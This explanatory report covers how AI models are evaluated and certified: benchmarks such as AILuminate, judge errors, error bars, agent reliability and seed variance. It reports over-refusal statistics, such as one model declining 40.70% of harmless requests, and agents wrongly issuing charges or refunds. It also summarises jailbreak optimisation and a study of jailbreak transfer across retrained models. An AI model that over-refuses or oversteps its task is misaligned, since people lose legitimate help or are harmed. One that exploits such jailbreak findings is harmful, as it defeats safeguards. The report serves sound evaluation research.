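# How tests and interpretability make the properties of AI models measurable and certifiable

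## What it takes to measure a property of an AI model

AI evaluation measures and predicts how AI systems behave so that people can decide whether and how to use them. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, gives a similar definition. Typically, an evaluator gives a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Some evaluations test what a system can do, such as break into a computer network, while others test what it tends to do, such as help a stranger who asks for a bomb recipe. The results are numbers. A certificate is a statement, based on such numbers, that a named system meets a stated threshold on a stated property, with the conditions and confidence attached.

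Demand for such statements rose sharply in late 2026. In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. By December, they had agreed to hire auditors by the end of that month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. One of those evaluators, Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce, still counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found no standard for what a rigorous audit entails.

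### The object under test

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine those probabilities. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the model's outputs fit the training material, and later until they fit examples and ratings of good conduct. A training run is one complete execution of this process. A checkpoint is any saved set of weights, and developers save many during a run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results for the final checkpoints unless it notes otherwise.

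Chance affects a model during both training and use. A seed is a number that fixes a procedure's random choices, such as the initial weights or the order of the training data. Changing only the seed produces a different checkpoint. When the model answers, the software draws each fragment at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a recipe the next. Testers often set the "temperature", which controls how much the draw varies, to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely fragment. This makes results easier to repeat, but users may have a different setting.

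A deployed model is also more than a checkpoint. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells them as two products because Fable has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a provider places before the conversation, also affects behavior. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its claude.ai site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Whether a model refuses a request therefore depends on its configuration, so any claim about refusals must specify the configuration.

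Anyone with a model's weights can inspect every number, but this helps little in measuring the model's properties. Each output depends on the exact wording of the prompt and on a vast number of weights acting together, and no single weight holds a rule such as "decline requests for nerve gas". The sure way to find out how the model will respond to a given prompt is to run the model on that prompt, but nobody can run every prompt.

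The three ways to get evidence under these conditions are behavioural tests, interpretability and proof. A behavioural test runs the system on a sample of inputs and records the outputs, so the results are evidence about untested inputs only as far as the sample resembles them. Interpretability examines the activity inside the network, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which break it down into a dictionary of features. It might one day warn of behaviour that no test has triggered, but an internal reading is also a measurement, and somebody has to check it against what the model does. Burden and colleagues leave interpretability out of their definition of evaluation because it aims to understand inner workings instead of measuring behaviour directly. A proof shows mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. It needs an exactly defined property, such as "never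 produces more than 1,000 words". No one has an exact definition of harm, so "never produces anything harmful" cannot be proved, and nearly all the evidence about refusals is behavioural.

### From a property to a certificate

Certifying that a model refuses harmful requests involves defining the construct to be measured, choosing a set of tasks, setting a scoring rule, estimating the result and its uncertainty, setting a threshold, and issuing the certificate. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) documents almost all of these steps for one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. The benchmark, also called AILuminate, comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics.

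A construct is a property that no one can observe directly and that testers infer from indicators. The term comes from psychology. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recounts how Cronbach and Meehl formalised the question of whether a test captures a construct. For example, testers can observe a single refusal, but they have to infer a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They also have to define "harmful". The AILuminate benchmark lists 12 hazards. Under violent crimes, a response may describe a crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Under specialised advice, a response passes if it carries a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is true. Reasonable people could choose different rules, which would change the score.

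What a test treats as one property may also be several. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether one underlying tendency could explain the results of 81 models on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They found that it could not, at least for these models. A statistical model with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out results better than the best model with a single tendency (an error of 0.258 against 0.322). Two AI models with equal HarmBench scores may therefore fail on different kinds of requests.

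The next step is to assemble the tasks. For AILuminate, MLCommons bought 24,000 new prompts from three main suppliers and divided them at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. The prompts imitate naive users, who ask outright, and users who know a little about safeguards and offer an excuse. They do not imitate experts who adapt their attack to the model's replies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against deliberate attempts to get round its safeguards. In an exploratory study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. Long conversations are another gap, since 68% of the safety benchmarks reviewed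 in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) rely on single exchanges.

Each response must then be labelled, and with 12,000 responses per system, another model usually does this. A judge is any model or person that labels a model's outputs. AILuminate combines several judge models, some of which MLCommons tuned on responses that three human raters had labelled by majority vote. A judge can agree with humans on most responses and still miss every harmful one. For *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in requests that shift power, five annotators labelled 60 responses, and a majority of them marked 6 as harmful. The judge marked none, so it agreed with the majority on 54 of 60 responses (90%) but missed all six harmful ones. The annotators agreed only moderately among themselves, so their labels are an uncertain standard. Results can also depend on which of two plausible judges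 is used. When Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, swapped one judge for another in a pilot on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the measured rate of unsafe compliance rose from 6.4% to 17.4% on the same responses. Part of the difficulty is that a judge must decide both what a response contains and how bad it must be to count as a violation. The standard behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) now separates these decisions. Annotators score how far a response legitimises a hazard and how far it enables one, and a separate document sets which scores count as a violation.

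AILuminate's score is simple arithmetic:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%$$

The estimand, the exact quantity the tester wants to know, is the rate of violations over all prompts of this kind, of which the official 12,000 are a sample. Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of error: the choice of prompts, the randomness of the responses and the mistakes of the judges, which they think are the largest. Suppose, for example, that a model violates the standard on 1% of prompts, and the judges catch every violation but also flag 2% of harmless responses. The model's score would be about 3%. With 12,000 independent prompts, sampling error would move a 1% rate by only about 0.2 points in either direction. Adding prompts would reduce the sampling error but not the rate of false alarms.

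Thresholds turn the score into a grade. For "Excellent", AILuminate requires violations on no more than 0.1% of prompts, or 12 in 12,000. The other grades depend on a reference score, for which MLCommons uses the worse score of the two best-scoring small open models. If the reference is 2%, a model needs 1% or less for "Very Good" and falls to "Poor" at 6%. As small open models improve, an unchanged model's grade can fall. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their judges raise many false alarms, but argue that this affects the grades less than the scores because the reference carries the same bias. The shared bias protects the grades only partly. If the model in the invented case, which scored 3%, were the reference, a flawless model would still score 2% from false alarms alone. That is two thirds of the reference, so the flawless model would be graded "Good".

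The last step is to attach the result to a product. MLCommons (2026) plans to distil its benchmark results into a risk label for buyers and other non-specialists, arguing that management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 prescribe procedures but no empirical measure of acceptable risk. A label can remain in use after the model it describes has changed. Zhou and colleagues accessed two of their models through aliases, names that a provider can redirect to a new checkpoint, and neither provider returned an identifier for the version that answered. Their results therefore hold for those aliases on 24 October 2026, and readers cannot tell whether the aliases still refer to the same models.

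### Reliability and validity

Repeating a test averages out the random error from an unlucky draw of prompts, but it reproduces the systematic error from false alarms. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, takes two terms for this difference from the social sciences, reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, whether on a new day, with a new sample or with a new judge. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named after. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes several forms of this evidence: the test covers the whole property and not just the easy part, its scores correlate with an outside criterion, and they track related measures but not unrelated ones.

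A measure can be reliable without being valid, as refusal rates show. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 downloadable models on four benchmarks and used two judge models from different developers to label the responses. The two judges' results correlated at 0.990 on over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. On one benchmark, they put Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at 8.61% and 8.71%. On the benchmark OR-Bench, Airavata-7B declined 40.70% of harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B declined 0.80% and gave harmful answers to 0.16%. A buyer who took a high refusal rate as a sign of safety would therefore choose Airavata-7B, even though it gave harmful answers more often.

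Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance across all 21 models, and concluded that refusal rates carry essentially no information about vulnerability to harmful requests. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because with 21 models a correlation near zero is compatible with true values from roughly −0.46 to 0.41. The two judges also agreed poorly on harmful compliance. Their rates correlated at only 0.356, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.11% with one and 1.12% with the other. Such noise pulls correlations towards zero. Airavata's results are enough to support the narrower claim that a model can refuse a great deal and still be unsafe.

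### What a certifiable claim has to state

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) give a typical example of a published safety claim: "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench". They argue that a reader needs the prompt set, the judge's protocol, the scoring rubric and an identifier for the model version to evaluate it. Even then, the claim is descriptive. It becomes normative when someone uses it to argue that the model is safe enough to release, which requires a threshold and a reason for choosing it.

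A claim that someone could certify has six elements.

| Element | What the issuer states | For the refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Checkpoint, system prompt, filters and sampling settings | A numbered checkpoint with the public product's default settings |
| Property | The construct and the rule that decides a violation | No response enables, encourages or endorses a listed hazard |
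| Population of situations | Who asks, in what language, over how many turns, with how much effort to evade safeguards | Single English prompts from users without expert skill |
| Threshold | The value to meet, and why that value | Violations on fewer than 0.1% of such prompts |
| Confidence | How rarely the procedure would pass a system that misses the threshold, judge errors included | At most 1 time in 20 |
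| Issuer | Who ran the test, when, and with what ties to the developer | A named body, with a date and a disclosure of interests |

Such a claim is entirely conditional, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats safety claims in general the same way. Where nobody can justify an absolute threshold, it allows a comparative claim, for example that a system is at least as safe as its predecessor on relevant misuse benchmarks. The issuer then has to specify both systems, and the claim is easy to meet if the predecessor performed poorly.

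Confidence is the easiest element to misstate in published results. Al Hasan and Biswas report a harmful-compliance rate of 0.00% with a margin of ±0.00 for several models, but no finite set of prompts can rule out a small nonzero rate.

Disclosing the details of a test can make its results less reliable. MLCommons keeps its official prompts and the make-up of its judges secret because a developer who had them could tune a model to a perfect score without making it safe. But this secrecy also stops outsiders from rerunning the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let confidential reviewers see material that is too sensitive to publish, and where even that is impossible, they would not allow the claim to be used to justify a release. With either approach, most readers have to take the measurement on trust, so the issuer's competence and independence become part of the evidence.

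## How precise and repeatable a test score is

A published score usually comes from running a model once on one set of questions. Running the same checkpoint on those questions again would give a slightly different score, because the software samples the model's answers at random. A new set of questions of the same kind would also change the score. An error bar shows how much the score would vary across repetitions, so its correct width depends on whether each repetition uses the same questions or new ones. Retraining the model would add more variation, but here the checkpoint stays fixed.

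### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report simply as "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is the share of the benchmark's own questions that a model would answer correctly, on average. Generalized accuracy is the share it would answer correctly across all questions of that kind, of which the benchmark contains a sample.

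Take a model that answers 80% of 198 questions correctly, with one attempt at each. GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert-written science questions, has that many. The standard error is the typical distance between such a score and the true value, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates it as

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{198}}\approx 0.028$$

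or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Here that is about 5.6 points, so the interval runs from 74.4% to 85.6%. Evaluators who always work this way will capture the true value about 95 times in 100.

This interval suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, a second pass would give 80% again, so its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 80%, with no error bar. Its accuracy on other questions would be as uncertain as before.

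Real models are less regular. The variance of a single answer's score, 0.16 in this example, has two parts. The between-question part arises because the model's chance of success differs from one question to the next. The within-question part arises because the model sometimes gets the same question right and sometimes wrong. Suppose the two parts are equal, at 0.08 each. With K attempts per question, averaging divides the within-question part by K and leaves the other part alone. The squared standard error is then (0.08 + 0.08/K)/198 for generalized accuracy and (0.08/K)/198 for benchmark accuracy, which gives these 95% margins in percentage points:

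| Attempts per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.9 | ±5.6 |
| 4 | ±2.0 | ±4.4 |
| 10 | ±1.2 | ±4.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.9 |

An evaluator who runs each question only once cannot work out the benchmark column, because they cannot tell from one wrong answer whether the model would usually get that question right.

Sometimes only the fixed set of questions matters, as in a driving test with published questions, an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Most buyers, though, want to know how a model will do on questions that nobody has asked yet, so the wider interval is the right one for them. The choice of interval can change a ranking. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

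Generalized accuracy depends on the assumption, rarely strictly true, that someone drew the questions at random from a larger population. MLCommons did split its pool of AILuminate prompts at random, but the experts who wrote GPQA-Diamond had no such pool, and Miller calls the population hypothetical. The error bar therefore covers chance variation in which similar questions were chosen, but not any systematic difference between the test's questions and the ones users ask.

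The formula also treats every question as an independent draw. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. When Miller accounted for such clusters of related questions, using results from Anthropic models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The standard error tripled on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text.

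### Comparing two models

Often the real question is which of two models is better. If both have answered the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other question by question. The variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(A-B)=\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so the covariance between two models' scores is usually positive, and the difference between the scores is less noisy than it would be if they were independent. Miller points out that this gain in precision requires no new data.

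HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. Wang calculates that for two typical models that each solve about half of them, the gap between overall scores must reach 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing the answers, which means comparing the models problem by problem, reduces this to 8 points, and so does averaging over many attempts without pairing. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points, because pairing removes most of the effect of shared difficulty and averaging removes the luck of individual answers.

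Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that randomness in the models' answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. Repeating each question therefore helps more when comparing models than when scoring one. All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have right answers, so the pattern may not hold for refusal rates.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, when a test allows one attempt per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single score. On the 198-question test, a rival that scored 84% would lead by 4 points, but a statistically significant lead would have to be more than 5 points, which is larger than many announced improvements.

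### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues go further and fit a statistical model to every answer at once. They use a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other sciences that few AI evaluators have adopted. In its simplest form, it relates the probability $p_{ij}$ that AI model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly to the model's ability $\theta_j$ and the question's difficulty $d_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_j-d_i,\qquad d_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

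The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Ability is a fixed effect, meaning the evaluator wants to know its value for each AI model. Difficulty is a random effect, so the evaluator treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve with spread σ. The evaluator estimates σ and the abilities together by finding the values that best account for all the right and wrong answers. Because the curve also describes questions outside the benchmark, averaging the probability of success over the curve gives an estimate of generalized accuracy.

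Suppose an AI model has an ability of 3 and the question difficulties have a standard deviation of 3. The model will answer a question of average difficulty correctly 95% of the time and a question one standard deviation harder 50% of the time. Its average accuracy across the whole distribution of difficulties is about 81%. Differences between questions and variation within each question contribute almost equally to the variance of its scores, as in the table above.

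NIST applied the method to 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Its estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. Splitting the variance also revealed differences between tasks with similar average scores. A set of models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small data tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their success varied more between questions. The reverse was true on the argument task. An evaluator who wanted more precision would therefore gain more from adding new questions to the table task and from repeating attempts on the argument task.

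Question writers labelled the GPQA-Diamond questions by level, from hard undergraduate to expert, but the labels were only weakly related to the difficulty that NIST estimated from the models' answers. The median question at each of three levels was about equally hard. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different things difficult, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, the labels alone are not enough to support a claim such as "solves expert-level questions".

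The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for example that question difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check these assumptions. Wang doubts item response theory, a related family of methods that also estimates how hard each question is. When answers vary a lot by chance, the results on any one question contain little signal, so the estimated difficulty of a single question is less reliable than the estimated spread of difficulty across the whole set.

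### Temperature, wording and software

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats questions, rewordings of the prompt and repeated attempts as samples, and temperature, the choice of model and the scoring method as fixed parts of the design. Averaging over more samples reduces the sampling error but not the error from the fixed choices. Unless the evaluator averages over several designs, the report should show how much the score moves when each fixed choice changes.

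Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make scores repeatable, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies across a set of true/false questions and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes a certain success and every chance below it a certain failure. This removes the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated attempts at the same questions cannot reduce it. Temperature zero can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the chances are spread evenly between one third and 1.

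Even at temperature zero, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that answers still varied between runs. One likely cause is that a provider's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the arithmetic is rounded. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns evaluators about this in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It adds that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because some store the weights at lower precision.

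The wording of a prompt can affect a model's output more than random variation between repeated samples does. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of models' output to prompts, 41% to the choice of model and 11% to repeated sampling. For fluency, it attributes only 4% to prompts and 34% to repeated sampling. Because prompt effects differ this much between measures, evaluators have to measure them for each test rather than apply a general allowance.

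### Staying valid with an imperfect judge

Judges are also sensitive to the wording and format of their prompts, which repeated runs with the same prompt would not reveal. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of tool-using models, one judge's alignment score varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures. Changing the format of the judge's prompt moved alignment by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and tested model, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the pairing. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) tried two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials each, and the majority verdict changed on several questions.

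An evaluator can still run a statistically valid test with a faulty judge. "Valid" here means that the procedure rarely certifies a model that misses the threshold, which is a narrower matter than whether the test measures what its name suggests. In the method of Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, people first label a small random sample of the model's responses. The judge labels the same sample, which gives estimates of its true positive rate (TPR), the share of real violations it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable responses it flags. The judge then labels a much larger set alone. If the permitted violation rate is α, a model exactly at that limit would have a flag rate of

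$$\alpha'=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

The evaluator subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in the large sample and in both error rates, and certifies the model only if its flag rate is below the result.

Suppose the limit is 5%, and people find 50 violations among 1,000 responses. The judge flags 45 of the 50 (90%) and 19 of the other 950 (2%). It would then flag 6.4% of responses from a model at the limit. With 12,000 responses in the large set and a 5% risk of wrongful certification, the margin is about 0.9 points, so a model passes if the judge flags less than about 5.5% of its responses. Without the correction for the judge's errors, a model with a true rate of 8% could pass, because a judge that missed half of all violations and raised no false alarms would flag only 4% of its responses.

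The 12,000 machine labels help surprisingly little in this example. A flag rate of 5.5% corresponds to a true violation rate of about 4.0%, and a test that used only the 1,000 human labels would pass a model with an observed rate of up to about 3.9%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the judge's false positive rate, which the evaluator knows only from the small sample. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge improves on human labels alone. If the limit were 1% and the model's true rate 0.8%, this judge would fail the condition, and the evaluator would do better to use only the human labels. A limit as strict as AILuminate's 0.1% requires a judge with a far lower false positive rate.

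Feng and colleagues tried the method on toxic comments, hate speech and responses from the model Alpaca-7B, and it kept wrongful certifications at about the intended 5%. The mathematical guarantee is approximate, and its error shrinks as the samples grow. It is less accurate when violations are rare, so they suggest exact Clopper–Pearson bounds for that case. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually passed more of the models that should have passed, but it reveals less about what is wrong with the judge. All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Where annotators disagree, as they did in *PowerBench*, the correction makes the judge match an uncertain standard.

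### What accuracy hides about agents

Repeated runs are both more expensive and more necessary when testing agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop). Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. According to a power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement on a 500-task programming benchmark takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

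Official guidance leaves the number of runs to the evaluator. NIST opened its draft AI 800-2 for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as presenting the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asks for repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on the draft and also recommends several runs, within the evaluator's budget. This guidance does not cover tests of agents, refusal tests or other tests of what a model tends to do, which safety claims most often need.

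The Princeton researchers based their comment on 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the full study, and its latest version covers 15 models. The researchers gave agents 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. Their twelve metrics cover four properties: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which includes how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm results. They call these properties together the agent's reliability, which is different from the reliability of a test score.

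One measure of outcome consistency shows whether an agent's repeated runs of the same task end the same way, which an average success rate does not show. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if exactly half of them succeed. The agent's consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

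An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks has a consistency of 1. An agent with a 60% chance on every task has the same accuracy, but its consistency approaches 0.04 over many runs. It has only an 8% chance of completing a given task five times in a row, though it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five runs. The first agent's owner can find the tasks it fails and stop giving it those tasks, but this wouldn't work for the second agent, which can fail any task. Five runs are few for this metric, because an agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

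Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when a tool failed or returned an error, but some did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. Recent models stated confidence levels that better matched their overall success rate. On GAIA, however, they had not become better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which users need to know to decide which ones to check. Rule violations became less common, and the most frequent kind was incorrect charges or refunds.

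Errors in the test caused some of the agents' apparent faults. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the main analysis uses only the other 26. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and predictability scores rose for almost every agent once the researchers removed the faulty tasks. The comparison between models is also slightly uneven, because the researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran with their providers' defaults. The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might have produced a different profile.

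Rabanser and colleagues address a more basic objection, that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. They accept this at the limit but point out that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They also grant that consistency is not always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool. Consistency matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be useful to a programmer who reviews its code, but a poor choice for issuing refunds on its own.

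## Whether a measurement survives retraining

A test score describes the checkpoint that was tested, but researchers often want to draw conclusions about the recipe, meaning the data, architecture and procedure that produced the checkpoint. For example, they may want to claim that a certain way of filtering the training data makes models safer. The same recipe produces a different checkpoint with each random seed, and a single checkpoint cannot show how much they differ. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the artifact, a particular model, from the procedure that created it. A claim about the artifact is enough for a buyer who uses one fixed checkpoint, but a developer training the next version or a researcher recommending a method to others needs a claim about the procedure.

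### Underspecification

Engineers usually check a trained model on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on this check. Which of these models the developer gets depends on chance, and they may behave differently on other inputs.

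D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the standard test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the standard images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Misleading training data alone would have given every copy the same defect, and testing one copy would have been enough to find it.

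Sellam and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models by training 25 copies of BERT, an early Google model, from different random seeds. They used the copies to build systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was fairly steady, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points. They measured gender bias as the correlation between a system's gender associations for 60 occupations and employment statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, so a researcher with only one copy could have reported almost no bias or a strong bias.

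The Multi-Bootstrap is a significance test that repeatedly redraws both the training seeds and the test examples and recomputes the result each time. In a comparison of two ways of reducing the bias, the difference was not significant (p = 0.132). Redrawing only the seeds would have given p = 0.005, which looks like strong evidence. A claim about a training recipe therefore needs an error bar that covers variation in both the test examples and the training seeds.

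van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 training runs of newer language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (another word for weights). Average accuracy was similar across seeds except in two runs, both of which had sudden spikes in error during training. The individual answers were less stable. Agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gender bias scores also varied a great deal, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small or poor-quality tests, not to real differences in bias. Any study of retraining has to deal with this problem, because two noisy measurements will disagree even if the models are identical.

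### The jailbreak study

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model retrained on the same data, with the same safety training, breaks on the same jailbreaks as the original. The study starts from *DataDecide* (2025), a public suite of models trained on 25 collections of text, called data recipes. For each recipe, the suite has three models with a billion parameters each that differ only in their pretraining seed. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 pretrained models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

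Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public benchmarks 20 times. A judge model, WildGuard, labelled each response as a refusal or not. The share of non-refusals is the model's vulnerability to that prompt. Chang and colleagues correlated the vulnerabilities of every pair of models across the prompts. The correlation shows whether the same prompts tend to break both models, regardless of which model is weaker overall. If one model failed exactly ten percentage points more often than another on every prompt, the two would still correlate at 1.

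With only 20 responses per prompt, luck affects every vulnerability figure. A prompt that works half the time has a standard error of about 11 points, so even identical models would correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues removed this effect with a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the observed correlation between models a and b, and ρ is each model's reliability, the correlation to expect between two separate sets of 20 responses from the same model. They estimated ρ by splitting a model's responses into two sets of ten and calculating the correlation h between them. Measurements from ten responses are noisier than measurements from 20, so they adjusted h with the formula ρ = 2h/(1 + h).

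Suppose the halves correlate at 0.896 for both models. The reliability is then 2 × 0.896/1.896, or about 0.945, which is typical of the study. In an early batch of twelve models, the observed correlation was 0.930 between models that shared a pretraining run and 0.767 between models from different runs on the same data. Dividing by 0.945 gives about 0.984 and 0.812. Noise therefore explains most of the shortfall from 1 for models that shared a run, but less than a quarter of it for models from different runs. Chang and colleagues had also post-trained twelve models a second time with unchanged seeds, which let them check the correction. The duplicates had an observed correlation of 0.945 and a corrected one of 0.9999.

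The results for all 150 models, which had the same post-training recipe throughout, were as follows:

| Measure | Same pretraining run, new post-training seed | New pretraining run, same data | New run, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation across prompts | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Success of one model's most effective tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
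| Prompts that work at least 90% of the time on one model and also do so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

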